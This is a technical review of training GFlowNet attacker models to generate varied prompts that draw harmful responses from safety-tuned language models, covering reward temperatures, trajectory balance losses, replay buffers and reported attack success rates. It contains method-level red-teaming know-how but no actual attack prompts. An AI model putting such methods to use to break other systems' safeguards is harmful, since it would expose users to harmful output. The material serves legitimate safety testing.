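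If prompts of every length are equally harmful, the ideal attacker at γ = 1 writes each length as often as the reference model does. The reward favours short prompts individually, but there are far more long prompts, and the two effects cancel. For example, if the reference model always chooses among 13 equally likely next words, which corresponds to a loss of about 2.6 per word, each extra word makes a particular prompt 13 times less likely, but there are also 13 times as many prompts of that length.

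With other values of γ, the effects no longer cancel. At γ = 0.5, each extra word divides a prompt's naturalness factor by 169 while the number of prompts grows only 13-fold, so the share of long prompts shrinks by a factor of 13 per word compared with the reference model. At γ = 2, each word divides the naturalness factor by only 3.6, so the share of long prompts grows by a factor of 3.6 per word. A developer who raises γ to weaken the reference model's influence may therefore also get much longer prompts.

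Even at γ = 1, the balance depends on the attacker spreading its probability over many prompts. An attacker that has collapsed onto a single prompt gets no benefit from the number of alternatives. It incurs a penalty of 26 each time it repeats the prompt at −26, and 83 each time it repeats the one at −83, so the reward favors collapsing onto a short prompt. This fits what Kwon and colleagues observed when they ran Lee and colleagues' method. The attacker wrote mostly short, simple prompts, which they attributed to unstable training.

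### Training with different values of β

To test how much the choice of β matters, Lee and colleagues trained a separate GFlowNet attacker at each of eleven values, from 0.01 to 0.1 in steps of 0.01, plus 1.0. For each attacker, they plotted the share of prompts that drew a harmful response against the average distance between the prompts' embeddings. They then ran the second training stage on the successful prompts each run had collected and plotted the resulting attackers the same way.

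At some values of β, the attackers trained only with GFlowNet elicited many harmful responses but with much less variety, and at others their prompts were varied but often failed. Attackers that also went through the second stage stayed effective and varied across the whole range of β. The second stage is less sensitive to β because it weights all stored prompts above a fixed quality threshold equally, regardless of their reward.

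The experiment changed β but not γ, so it altered both the balance between harm and naturalness and how peaked the distribution was. It can't show which of these caused the swing. It also tested no β between 0.1 and 1.0, the range in which weak prompts start to dominate in the example with 1,011 prompts.

The target distribution probably doesn't explain all of the trouble. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues attacked the safety-tuned model Gemma-2b-it. About 4% of prompts succeeded after the initial training on harmful prompts alone, and about 12% succeeded after GFlowNet training with β at 0.1. But an exact sampler at β = 0.1 should succeed almost every time. Suppose that the successful 4% have harm scores of 0.9 and the rest have scores of 0.1. Each successful prompt then gets about 3.5 billion times the weight of an equally natural failure, more than enough to offset there being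 24 failures for each success. Reliable prompts for this target do exist, since the attacker reached 85% after the second stage. So the GFlowNet attacker must have ended its training far from its target distribution. Lee and colleagues suspect that safety tuning leaves too few successful prompts for the attacker to learn from.

### Why peaked rewards are hard to learn

A small β also makes training harder, because trajectory balance squares the attacker's errors on the log scale. At β = 0.1, prompts with harm scores of 0.01 and 1 differ by 46 in log reward. At β = 0.01 they differ by 460, and an error of 460 adds 100 times as much to the loss as an error of 46. A few such prompts can dominate an update. Lowering β also magnifies random variation in the scores in the same proportion.

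Researchers who use GFlowNets for molecules and other designs have studied this for longer. They usually raise the whole reward to a power, often also called β. Unlike a higher temperature, a larger exponent favours high rewards more strongly. An exponent of 10 corresponds to a harm temperature of 0.1, except that Lee and colleagues temper harm and naturalness separately.

In *QGFN*, increasing the exponent at first raised the average reward of the generated molecules. Beyond some point, variety collapsed because the model concentrated around a few high-reward molecules and stopped exploring. The best exponent also depends on the task. *Exploring Multiple High-Scoring Subspaces in Generative Flow Networks* (2026) reports that on one RNA-design task, an exponent of 20 gave the best results and an exponent of 1 clearly the worst. On a harder task, 10 was best overall, while 20 gave a higher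 average reward but training became unstable.

Very large exponents don't necessarily break training completely. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested exponents up to 8,192 to see whether a few excellent objects could outweigh an enormous number of poor ones. The loss reached the millions, yet the models still performed decently, apparently because the training procedure limited the size of each update and used a loss designed to reduce noise. But no exponent matched the best result from the paper's alternative method, which generated better and more varied objects.

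### Setting the temperature after training

If the right temperature is unknown in advance, it would help to train one attacker and choose the temperature later. Kim, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Scale Logits for Temperature-Conditional GFlowNets*, developed a way to do this for molecules and biological sequences. The model receives the exponent as an additional input and learns a distribution for each exponent. The estimate of Z must also depend on the exponent, because the sum of the rewards changes with it. This approach is meant to let the model learn the general structure of the problem from mild exponents, where training is easy, and apply it to sharp ones.

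Different exponents require outputs of very different sizes, and Kim and colleagues found one model for all exponents harder to train than a separate model for each. They added a small network that converts the exponent into a single number, and the model divides all its logits (the raw numbers that a network turns into probabilities for the next step) by that number. The main network then doesn't have to learn from scratch how strongly to favor the most likely steps at each exponent. This made training smoother and faster in their experiments.

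A later comparison in *QGFN*, by a team that included two of the same authors, was less favourable. On a molecule task, Kim and colleagues' model reached an average reward of 0.72, compared with 0.78 for an ordinary GFlowNet, and its molecules were more alike. The comparison limited the model to an exponent that kept similarity within bounds, because larger exponents made variety collapse.

*QGFN* instead trains a second model alongside the GFlowNet to predict the reward that each possible next step will eventually lead to. During sampling, the system can discard steps whose predicted reward falls below some fraction of the best one, and the user can change that fraction without retraining. On the same molecule task, this raised the average reward to 0.97, with slightly more variety than the ordinary GFlowNet. The method requires training and storing a second model. For an attacker, that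 model would also have to predict from a half-written prompt how the target will respond to the finished one, which may be considerably harder than judging a half-built molecule.

Minsu Kim and Taeyoung Yun, who both worked on Kim and colleagues' paper, later worked on GFlowNet attackers for red-teaming, but the rewards in those later papers have a single β. *Neural Genetic Search in Discrete Spaces* (2025) follows Lee and colleagues' two training stages in its red-teaming experiments. One of its several baselines then makes a simpler adjustment, lowering the attacker's decoding temperature to values such as 0.5 and 0.8. Decoding temperature controls how strongly a language model prefers its most likely next tokens.

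Lowering the decoding temperature has a different effect from lowering β. If an attacker matched its target distribution exactly, a decoding temperature of 0.5 would act roughly like halving both β and γ. The match is only rough because decoding sharpens the choice of each token separately, not the probability of the whole prompt. The attacker would concentrate more on prompts it already writes often, whether they are common because they are harmful or because they read naturally. The balance between harm and naturalness would stay the same, and the lower γ would make the prompts shorter. After the second stage, the rewards no longer determine how often the attacker writes each stored prompt, so a lower decoding temperature mainly favours the kinds of prompt that were most common in the stored collection.

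## The trajectory balance loss and its normalizing constant

The reward determines how often the attacker should write each prompt. Training moves the attacker towards those frequencies using a loss, which measures how wrong the attacker is. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to adjust the weights. Lee and colleagues use trajectory balance, a loss that compares a prompt's log-probability with its log reward. In a correctly trained attacker, the two differ by the same amount, log Z, for every prompt, but nobody knows Z in advance. The original method learns an estimate of Z during training, and two later teams argue that this estimate causes much of the instability.

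### One path per prompt

In the picture of fluid flowing through pipes, an amount Z enters at the source, which for text is the empty prompt. The attacker's next-token probabilities divide the fluid at each junction. If the first token has a probability of 0.2, then 0.2 · Z flows towards it, and if the second token has a probability of 0.5 after the first, 0.1 · Z flows on from there. The amount that reaches the end of a prompt with T tokens is

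Z · p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}) = Z · p(x)

Only one sequence of tokens leads to a given prompt, so no fluid arrives by another route, and the flows balance when Z · p(x) = R(x). (A molecule with several assembly orders has several routes, and the loss then needs another term to divide the reward among them.) Taking logarithms and moving everything to one side gives the gap

δ(x) = log Z + log p(x) − log R(x)

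The trajectory balance loss is δ(x)². It uses logarithms because rewards can differ by a factor of 10²⁰ at β = 0.1, so a squared error on the raw rewards would depend almost entirely on the prompts with the highest rewards.

The reward doesn't depend on the attacker's weights, so the gradient with respect to those weights is 2 · δ(x) · ∇ log p(x), as in the comparison with reverse KL. The gradient with respect to log Z is 2 · δ(x). A positive gap δ(x) means the attacker writes the prompt too often for its reward. Training moves against the gradient, so the update lowers the prompt's probability when the gap is positive and raises it when the gap is negative.

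The log-probability of a prompt is a sum over its tokens, and the same δ(x) multiplies the gradient of every token. If one word in a twenty-token prompt was responsible for the harmful response, the loss still credits all twenty tokens equally. Older GFlowNet losses work step by step, comparing the flow into and out of one state at a time. When a model trained this way finds a surprisingly good object, the first steps are updated to reflect it only as later samples pass through the states in between. *Trajectory balance* introduced its loss to avoid this delay, but acknowledges that using a single error for a whole path may make the gradient noisier. Kwon and colleagues nonetheless consider that the step-by-step losses require too much computation for language models.

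### Three prompts

Suppose only three prompts exist, with rewards 4, 3 and 1, so Z is 8. The attacker currently generates them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Reward | Correct probability | Current probability | Gap with Z = 8 | Gap with Z = 1 | Gap with Z = 1, minus the batch mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.34 | −1.74 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.2 | −0.63 | −2.71 | −0.72 |
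| 1 | 0.125 | 0.1 | −0.22 | −2.30 | −0.31 |

With the correct Z, the update lowers the probability of the first prompt and raises that of the other two, as it should. If Z is set to 1 instead, every gap falls by log 8, or about 2.08. All three gaps become negative, so the update raises the probability of whichever prompt the attacker samples.

The three probabilities can't all rise, because they have to sum to one. On average, the wrong Z does no damage, because the term containing log Z averages to zero over the attacker's own prompts, as Whitammer and colleagues' comparison with reverse KL showed. But training uses finite batches. In a batch of ten, the attacker would on average write the first prompt seven times, the second twice and the third once. Suppose it instead writes the first prompt eight times and the others once each, and has one adjustable logit per prompt. With Z = 8, the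 batch lowers the first prompt's probability and raises the other two. With Z = 1, the one extra copy of the first prompt is enough to make the batch raise the first prompt's probability and lower the second's.

Training on stored prompts makes the problem worse, because their errors don't average out. If the replay buffer contains mostly copies of the first prompt, an attacker trained with Z = 1 learns to write that prompt more often each time it comes up, even though the attacker already writes it too often.

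Subtracting the batch's mean gap from each gap solves most of this. The last column of the table shows the result for a batch that contains the prompts in their current proportions, where the mean gap at Z = 1 is −1.99. All the signs are correct again. Any other wrong value of Z would give the same column, because log Z adds the same amount to every gap and the subtraction removes it.

A small batch can still move a prompt's probability in the wrong direction. The second and third prompts should both become more likely, but if a batch contains only these two, their gaps after subtraction are −0.20 and +0.20. The third prompt then becomes less likely because it is less underrepresented than the second.

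### Learning Z during training

Lee and colleagues treat log Z as a trainable parameter. Positive gaps lower it and negative gaps raise it, so it settles at the average of log R(x) − log p(x), where the average gap is zero. Over the attacker's own prompts, that average equals the true log Z minus the KL divergence from the attacker to its target. In the three-prompt example, the average is 1.99 and the true log Z is 2.08. The learned estimate is therefore slightly too low until the attacker matches its target. This does little harm, but an estimate that is still far from settling when the attacker has already changed a great deal does more.

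How quickly log Z settles depends on its learning rate. Lee and colleagues train with AdamW, which rescales gradients so that each parameter moves by roughly the learning rate at each step. They list a rate of 0.0001 and 5,000 iterations. At that rate, log Z could change by only about 0.5 over the whole run. For this reason, GFlowNet implementations often give log Z a much larger learning rate than the other parameters.

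How far the estimate of log Z has to move depends on the reward. With γ = 1, Lee and colleagues' Z is the average of exp(ℓ(x)/β) over the reference model's prompts, which can't exceed 1. If 4% of those prompts had a harm score of 0.9 and the rest had scores near zero, log Z would be about −4.3. Kwon and colleagues replace the reference model's probability with a fluency cutoff, so their Z is the sum of the harm scores of all sufficiently fluent prompts, of which there are a vast number. If the attacker's prompts are about as improbable as Lee and colleagues' three examples, with log-probabilities from −26 to −88, log Z must be several dozen. An estimate that starts at zero would then make almost every gap strongly negative, as in the Z = 1 column.

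Something similar seems to have happened in a molecule experiment by Kwon and colleagues. Ordinary trajectory balance didn't converge when they started Z at 0, presumably on the log scale, but it did when they started at 10. The model built each molecule from a sequence of ten fragments, each chosen from ten options, so there were ten billion possible sequences. If most of them had rewards near 1, the true log Z was about 23. The listed learning rate was 0.0005 over 1,500 steps, so an optimizer like AdamW would have moved log Z by less than 1 unless log Z had its own learning rate. The failure may have come more from the starting value and the learning rate than from learning Z itself.

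### Replacing Z with the batch's own estimate

There is a simple way to avoid the delay. Write f(x) = log p(x) − log R(x), which is the gap without log Z. For a batch of N prompts, the value of log Z that minimizes the average squared gap is minus the mean of f. Inserting that value leaves

(1/N) · Σ [f(xᵢ) − f̄]²

where f̄ is the batch mean. This is the variance of f within the batch, and it contains no Z.

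*Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets* (2023) introduced this as the log-partition variance loss ("partition function" is another name for Z). Its GFlowNet learns to schedule the operations in a computation graph, and each graph has its own Z. A second network trained to predict log Z from the graph performed poorly when the values differed widely between graphs. According to the paper, a wrong estimate can also change the direction of the gradient, as the batch of ten illustrates.

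The replacement loss uses a separate estimate of log Z from each sample. For text, the estimate is log R(x) − log p(x). In the three-prompt example, the estimates are 1.74, 2.71 and 2.30. For a perfectly trained attacker, all three would equal 2.08. The loss measures how much the estimates differ, so reducing it brings the attacker closer to its target without requiring the true value of log Z.

A learned Z averages over many batches, so it is stable but adjusts slowly as the attacker changes. An estimate from the current batch adjusts immediately but is noisier. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 10, their mean has a standard error of 2.9 with Kwon and colleagues' batches of 12 prompts and 0.9 with Lee and colleagues' batches of 128.

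### Contrastive trajectory balance

Kwon and colleagues remove Z by comparing prompts in pairs. They call their loss contrastive trajectory balance:

[log (p(x₁)/p(x₂)) − log (R(x₁)/R(x₂))]² = [f(x₁) − f(x₂)]²

Z cancels because it would add the same amount to both sides of the comparison. In the example, the attacker writes the first prompt 3.5 times as often as the second, but sampling in proportion to reward requires a ratio of 4 to 3. The difference between the two values of f is 0.97, so the update lowers the probability of the first prompt and raises that of the second.

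Their proof that this loss has the same optimum as trajectory balance takes a few lines. Draw x₁ and x₂ independently from the attacker and expand the square. With E for the average,

E[(f(x₁) − f(x₂))²] = 2 · E[f(x)²] − 2 · (E[f(x)])² = 2 · Var(f)

The variance of f(x) = log p(x) − log R(x) is zero only if f has the same value, C, for every prompt the attacker can write. This includes every string, because a language model gives each one some probability. Then p(x) = e^C · R(x). Since the probabilities sum to one, e^C = 1/Z, so the attacker matches its target. Conversely, if the attacker matches its target, f equals −log Z everywhere and every pair has zero loss. The proof requires every reward to be positive, which adding a tiny constant to the reward guarantees.

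The guarantee holds only when the loss is exactly zero. On the attacker's own prompts, this loss, like reverse KL, barely penalizes missing a kind of attack. If the attacker reproduces one of two equally weighted kinds and writes the other with a total probability of 10⁻³⁰, the variance is around 5 · 10⁻²⁷. A learned Z wouldn't help, because the estimate of log Z would fall by log 2 and eliminate the gaps for the first kind.

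Kwon and colleagues compare their loss with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for training language models on pairs of outputs in which one is labelled as better. DPO also avoids computing Z, but they argue that it keeps raising the probability of the better output relative to the worse one, with no fixed ratio at which to stop. If the label always favours the prompt with the higher reward, DPO would make the first prompt in the example even more likely relative to the second, although the attacker already writes it far too often, whereas the contrastive loss would make it less likely. They acknowledge that contrastive balance, a loss that Da Silva and colleagues proposed in 2024 for combining GFlowNets trained on separate machines, already had the same pairwise form.

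### All pairs in a batch give the batch variance

The proof concerns averages over endless samples, but the same algebra works for any finite batch. Averaging the loss over all N² ordered pairs, including each prompt paired with itself, gives

(1/N²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ [f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)]² = 2 · (1/N) · Σᵢ [f(xᵢ) − f̄]²

The right-hand side is exactly twice the batch variance, so contrastive trajectory balance over all pairs is twice the log-variance loss. This holds whether the prompts came from the attacker or from a replay buffer, because the identity is true of any N numbers.

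Kwon and colleagues compare the loss with a learned log Z and the batch-variance loss as if they were different methods. In an appendix, they replace the learned log Z with minus the batch mean of f, which makes the loss the batch variance of f, and call this the "mean" variant. A "median" variant uses the batch median instead. All the versions in the table use the fluency cutoff.

| Treatment of Z | Unique attacks | Attack success rate |
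|---|---|---|
| Learned | 67 | 85.8% |
| Batch mean | 106 | 91.4% |
| Batch median | 110 | 86.7% |
| All pairs | 108 | 82.9% |

The mean and pairwise versions differ by 8.5 percentage points in success rate, but the choice of loss can't be the reason. The gradient is the same whether it passes through the batch mean or treats the mean as a constant, because the extra term would be the gradient of the mean multiplied by the sum of f(xᵢ) − f̄ over the batch, which is zero.

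The size of the steps is one possible explanation. Kwon and colleagues' published algorithm adds up the squared differences over distinct pairs and doesn't divide by the number of pairs. With twelve prompts, the sum over the 66 pairs is 144 times the batch variance, so plain gradient descent would take steps 144 times as large. If they trained with AdamW, as Lee and colleagues did, its rescaling would cancel most of that factor, but a cap on the size of the gradient could still make the runs differ.

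Chance could also explain the differences. The paper does not report the number of runs or the spread for these four results. In its main experiment, the full method, which also ignores pairs whose rewards differ too little to be trusted, averaged 134 unique attacks over three runs, with a standard deviation of 13. Its success rate had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. What appears to be the same configuration scored 121 in the ablation and 107 in a separate comparison of clustering methods. The differences between 106, 108 and 110 are therefore uninformative. The 8.5-point gap in success rate is larger, but if the spread is similar, it is only about twice the typical difference between two single runs.

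The advantage over the learned Z looks more reliable. Three versions without a learned Z each found about 40 more unique attacks than the version with one, roughly three times the run-to-run standard deviation. Kwon and colleagues conclude that pairwise comparison has no consistent advantage over batch statistics, and that it is useful because it allows unreliable pairs to be discarded. Comparing all pairs adds negligible computation, raising the time spent on the loss from 0.05 to 0.9 milliseconds in a training step that takes more than four seconds.

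Batch means are also sensitive to outliers here, because text that fails the fluency check gets a log reward of −300. One such prompt in a batch of twelve raises the mean of f by roughly 25, which makes the other eleven prompts all appear too rare by that amount. A median would barely move, but the median version did about as well as the others, so either these outliers were rare or their effect was small compared with the other noise.

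### GFlowRL's estimate and its clipping

Liu and colleagues arrived at the batch mean from a different direction. They train reasoning models, which receive a mathematics or programming problem q and write a solution x. The target distribution for each problem is

p*(x | q) = p_ref(x | q) · exp(r/β) / Z(q)

where r is the score of the solution. Z now depends on the problem, because some problems are easier than others. The earlier method FlowRL predicts log Z(q) with a three-layer network that reads the model's internal representation of the problem. GFlowRL removes this network.

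It samples a group of 16 solutions to each problem and averages their individual estimates:

log Z(q) ≈ average of [r/β + log p_ref(x | q) − log p_old(x | q)]

Here p_old is the model at the time of sampling. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used relative of PPO, scores each solution against the average of its group. Because GRPO already samples such groups, the estimate requires no extra solutions. Training treats the estimate as a constant.

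The next step computes the gap for each solution, with the log-probability ratio divided by the number of tokens T:

g = log Z(q) + (1/T) · log [p_old(x | q) / p_ref(x | q)] − r/β

GFlowRL then clips g, replacing values outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. If g_c is the clipped gap, the loss is the weighted average of

[g_c + (1/T) · log (p(x | q) / p_old(x | q))]²

The loss is zero when the model has changed the solution's average log-probability per token by −g_c. Clipping therefore limits the change required for any one solution. The weights correct for differences between the model that sampled the solutions and the one being updated, with an upper limit so that no solution dominates. Because the weights are always positive, they don't change where the loss is zero.

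Without clipping, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 40.92% to 37.02%, and the average gradient size rose about sixfold. Liu and colleagues set the upper limit further from zero than the lower one and say that this leaves more room to raise the probability of correct but rare solutions. In their printed formulas, however, a positive gap means that a solution is too common, so the wider upper limit leaves more room to lower probabilities instead.

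Dividing by length has a cost that the paper acknowledges. The loss now reaches zero at

p(x | q) = p_ref(x | q) · exp(T · (r/β − log Z(q)))

which is no longer proportional to the intended reward unless all solutions have the same length. Suppose that r/β exceeds the estimate of log Z(q) by 0.5. Relative to the reference model, the training multiplies the probability of a 10-token output by about 150 and that of an equally good 20-token output by about 22,000. Liu and colleagues expect little distortion because solutions to the same problem have similar lengths. An attacker has no such assurance, since harmful prompts can be short or long. The printed formula for the estimate of log Z(q) also lacks the division by T that appears in the gap. If the code has the same mismatch, the gaps in a group don't average to zero, which is the main purpose of the estimate.

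### The evidence against FlowRL's learned Z

Liu and colleagues tested whether FlowRL's network contributes anything by replacing its output with random noise. At each training step they drew log Z from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, chosen to match the values the network produces. If the network had learned something useful about each problem, accuracy should have dropped. For a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 36.19% with noise and 35.61% with the network.

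The averages were similar, but results on individual benchmarks differed more. Noise did better on three of the six, by up to 8 points, and worse on the other three, by up to 5 points. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the network scored clearly higher than noise, 48.39% to 44.73%, so it was of some use at that size. GFlowRL, which removes the network, still did better than both, at 50.42%.

A synthetic test suggests why the network for Z might contribute little in short runs. The models had to reproduce a distribution with three separate peaks in 100 dimensions. After 500 steps, GFlowRL had begun to reproduce the peaks and GRPO had collapsed onto one of them, while FlowRL and its noise version both produced samples spread almost evenly over the space. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the network for Z starting with random weights and having only a few hundred updates in which to learn,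 whereas the language model starts with extensive training and needs only small adjustments.

Their second piece of evidence is the size of FlowRL's gradients. In its public training log, 55 of 421 steps had a gradient norm of at least one million, the first at step 106. The largest norm was about 10¹⁷ and the median was above 1,000, while GRPO and GFlowRL averaged 0.24 and 0.07 and never exceeded 6.2. FlowRL also failed to converge on two mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token, and on red-teaming, where GFlowRL trained stably.

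It is less clear that the learned Z caused the explosions. If its values stay within a few units of 0.5, as assumed in the noise experiment, they can't by themselves produce gradients of 10¹⁷. The gradients may have exploded inside the network that predicts Z, log Z may have become extreme at those steps, or long solutions may have produced extreme probability ratios. Gradient norms for the noise version would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison covers only FlowRL, GRPO and GFlowRL.

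Another result shows how hard it is to isolate the role of Z. Liu and colleagues write that the log-variance loss from *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets* barely improved on the starting model. The only matching entry in their appendix is labelled as a constant log Z, and it reached 25.34%, compared with 23.02% before training and 40.92% for GFlowRL. But the log-variance loss has the same gradient as a loss that subtracts a fixed batch mean, which is how GFlowRL estimates log Z. The difference of more than 15 points must therefore come largely from something other than the estimate of log Z. Clipping accounts for about 4 points, and the division by length, the weights or other training settings presumably account for the rest.

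If the label instead means fixing log Z at one number, the result is still puzzling. The gradient depends linearly on log Z, so noise with a mean of 0.5 gives on average the same gradient as fixing log Z at 0.5. Yet the noise version scored 36.19%. Either the fixed number was a poor choice, or the two experiments differed in more than their treatment of Z.

### An attacker has only one Z

The evidence from FlowRL applies only partly to red-teaming attackers. A reasoning model needs a separate Z for every problem, and its training set contains more than 17,000 problems. An attacker that always starts from the same point, whether an empty text or a fixed instruction, has a single Z, so every prompt it samples helps to estimate that Z. Lee and colleagues use 128 prompts in each of 5,000 iterations, which gives 640,000 gaps in total.

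A single number also has no hidden layers in which gradients could explode. The gradient of the loss with respect to it is 2 · δ(x), which is large only when the gap δ(x) is large. Peaked rewards create such gaps, but these would produce a large gradient for the attacker's weights whatever estimate of Z was used.

Liu and colleagues tested one method with a single learned Z, FOR, which reached only 29.53% on mathematics. This result isn't a fair guide to red-teaming, because FOR uses the same Z for all problems. The correct values differ between problems, so training can't make one Z right for all of them. An attacker with one starting point has only one correct Z, so a single learned number is appropriate.

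The basic argument about speed does carry over, since a learned Z has to keep up with an attacker that starts with far more training. Z's learning rate and starting value matter a great deal. The most direct evidence is the ablation by Kwon and colleagues, in which the learned Z gave 67 unique attacks and the pairwise version 108. Their reward makes the true log Z much larger than in Lee and colleagues' method, which probably puts a learned estimate at a disadvantage. With the original kind of reward, the pairwise version led by only 20 to 14.

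But the size of log Z doesn't explain the whole pattern. When Kwon and colleagues set a minimum for the log-probability of the whole prompt instead of checking only its least likely tokens, log Z should still have been large, but the two versions scored 65 and 78. None of these comparisons includes a learned Z that starts from a batch estimate and has its own higher learning rate, which would be the natural way to test whether the problem is learning Z at all or learning it too slowly.

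## Exploration, replay buffers and a target that is retrained

A GFlowNet attacker learns only from the prompts in its training batches. With trajectory balance, a developer can choose where those prompts come from. The attacker can generate them as usual or with extra randomness, or they can come from a replay buffer, which stores earlier prompts and their scores.

### Learning from prompts of any origin

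This freedom exists because the exact solution makes the gap δ(x) zero for every prompt, whatever its source. Conversely, if the training mixture gives every possible prompt some chance of appearing, only the correct attacker brings the average squared gap to zero. Trajectory balance therefore doesn't need the importance weights that PPO would need to train on old prompts.

Suppose a successful prompt of twenty tokens has become 22,000 times less likely since the attacker generated it, a fall of 10 in log-probability. An exact importance weight would divide the prompt's influence on training by 22,000, so training on it would barely raise the prompt's probability. PPO uses a separate ratio for each token, here about 0.61 on average, so the tokens keep more influence. But these ratios ignore how rarely the attacker now generates the text before each token, so they are a reasonable approximation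 only while the attacker still resembles the version that generated the batch. If a successful token has become much more likely, PPO's clipping removes its influence. PPO therefore trains on recent batches and then discards them.

Under trajectory balance, a forgotten prompt whose gap was zero when the attacker wrote it now has a gap of −10, so training on it again raises its probability. The curiosity-driven PPO attacker also keeps its old prompts, but it uses them only to measure novelty, not for further training.

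Prompts that never enter a batch contribute no error to the loss. A language model gives every string some probability, so in theory every prompt will appear eventually, but training runs are short. Lee and colleagues train on 640,000 prompts, of which about 320,000 are newly sampled. A kind of attack that the attacker generates once in ten million prompts has about a 3% chance of appearing among them. Training on other prompts may still change its probability, because all prompts share the same weights, but nothing would steer that change towards the correct value.

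### Filling a batch

Lee and colleagues fill each of the 128 places in a batch from either the attacker or the replay buffer, with equal probability. When the attacker writes the prompt, its decoding temperature is equally likely to be 1 or a random number between 0.5 and 2. On average, a batch contains 64 stored prompts, 32 new prompts written at temperature 1, and 32 new prompts written at a random temperature, which is above 1 about two-thirds of the time.

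A temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more common. If the attacker gives one token a probability of 99% and the only alternative 1%, a temperature of 2 raises the alternative to about 9%. At that temperature, the attacker writes a prompt with three such 1% tokens and seventeen 90% tokens about 34 times as often, while a prompt of twenty 90% tokens becomes 38 times rarer. The first prompt would gain more if the higher temperature didn't also make its seventeen likely tokens less likely. With a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, more of the added randomness produces nonsense.

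The temperature affects only which prompts enter the batch. The loss still uses the attacker's ordinary probability of writing each prompt, so the extra randomness doesn't flatten the distribution the attacker learns.

The buffer stores each new prompt with its mean log harm score over five responses and its log-probability under the reference model, both before division by the temperatures β and γ. The training code can therefore change either temperature and recompute the reward of every old prompt without querying the target again. This seems necessary, since a later team that built on the code lists schedules that adjust the two parts of the reward over the first 1,000 to 2,000 steps.

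Reusing stored prompts also saves computation, because they need no new responses or classifier scores. Filling half of each batch from the buffer halves the number of responses generated over a full run, from 3.2 million to 1.6 million. This probably helps explain why the GFlowNet stage took about 42 hours against Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with 103 hours for the PPO attacker and 127 for REINFORCE. But a prompt whose five responses happened to be unusually harmful keeps its inflated score for as long as it stays in the buffer.

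Lee and colleagues credit this kind of exploration with finding attacks that PPO misses. Of the prompts generated during training against the same target, 9,021 from the GFlowNet run and none from the PPO run passed fixed thresholds for harm and naturalness. But the PPO attacker was also at a disadvantage because it learned from raw harm scores instead of log scores. A GFlowNet run without the buffer or the varied temperatures would show how much of the difference comes from exploration.

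### Entry rules for the buffer

Kwon and colleagues use a much smaller buffer with stricter entry conditions. It holds 1,000 prompts and accepts only those with a log reward of at least −2.5, with a similarity limit of 0.4 to keep out near-copies. Each batch of 12 contains 4 stored prompts and 8 new ones.

Without the similarity limit, an attacker that had just found an easy request could fill all 1,000 places in the buffer with variations on it within a few hundred steps, and replay would then reinforce the concentration on one request that it should counteract. But the limit changes only how often each kind of prompt appears in training, so the target distribution still contains just as many near-copies. The limit may also exclude useful comparisons, such as two prompts that differ by one word, where one draws a refusal and the other a harmful answer.

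If the reward is just the harm score, as in Kwon and colleagues' formula, a log reward of −2.5 corresponds to a score of about 0.08. The buffer therefore accepts partial successes but excludes clear refusals and text that fails the fluency check. The attacker can still learn from its current failures through its 8 fresh prompts. The minimum is more of a problem when the target is well defended. If every early prompt scores below 0.08, the buffer stays empty, and a prompt that raises the score from 0.001 to 0.05 is used only once, even though it is an improvement.

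Stored prompts affect training more than their share of the batch suggests, because the loss compares prompts in pairs. In a batch of 8 fresh and 4 stored prompts, 32 of the 66 pairs contain one of each and 6 contain two stored prompts. If the attacker has narrowed to one kind of attack, only a comparison with a stored prompt of another kind can reveal what is missing, because the attacker now gives that prompt far too little probability for its reward. Kwon and colleagues therefore describe the buffer as a set of global anchors.

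When the buffer is full, Lee and colleagues' original code deletes the lowest-scoring prompts first, which also favours high rewards. If it ranks prompts by the full reward, which penalizes length, the buffer will gradually fill with short, harmful prompts. Deleting the oldest prompts first avoids this bias, but the buffer eventually loses a rare prompt found early in training unless the attacker finds it again.

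### Separate machines for writing and learning

*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) builds on Lee and colleagues' code and takes off-policy training further. Its team includes Lee and several others who developed the original method. In ordinary training, the attacker writes a batch of prompts, waits for the scores, updates its weights and then writes the next batch. Writing is slow because each token depends on the ones before it, whereas an update can process all the tokens of a finished prompt at once. The paper runs writing and updating on separate processors so that neither has to wait for the other.

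One processor, the trainer, updates the attacker while the others, called searchers, use slightly outdated copies of it to write prompts, then score them and store the results. In the red-teaming experiments, the system pauses every 10 updates to move the new prompts into a shared buffer and give the searchers the latest weights. Even the newest prompts the trainer uses may come from a copy of the attacker that is up to 19 updates old. PPO would need to correct for that delay, but trajectory balance can use the prompts directly.

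The trainer also chooses prompts from a buffer of 100,000 or more. It takes a prompt from the most recent transfer with a set probability (0.5 or 0.6 in the Llama experiments). Otherwise it chooses a prompt of any age, favoring those with high rewards. Bartoldson and colleagues combine the two rules because high-reward prompts are rare, but training only on them could make the attacker's prompts less varied.

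The table compares their system with the first stage of Lee and colleagues' method. Cosine distance is the average distance between the embeddings of the generated prompts, so a larger value means more variety. GPU-hours are the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they ran.

| Attacker and method | GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours | Attack success rate | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, original | 1 | 11.9 | 12 | 96.6% | 0.65 |
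| GPT-2, asynchronous | 4 | 1.7 | 7 | 94.5% | 0.42 |
| GPT-2, asynchronous | 16 | 2.5 | 40 | 96.0% | 0.45 |
| GPT-2, asynchronous | 64 | 2.9 | 186 | 97.6% | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, original | 1 | 37.4 | 37 | 100.0% | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, asynchronous, buffer of 130,000 | 8 | 5.7 | 46 | 98.1% | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, asynchronous, buffer of 150,000 | 8 | 5.7 | 46 | 94.8% | 0.37 |

Training was about seven times faster with both attackers, but it used more processors. The smallest GPT-2 run still used fewer GPU-hours than the original, while the Llama runs used slightly more, so the faster training doesn't necessarily save money.

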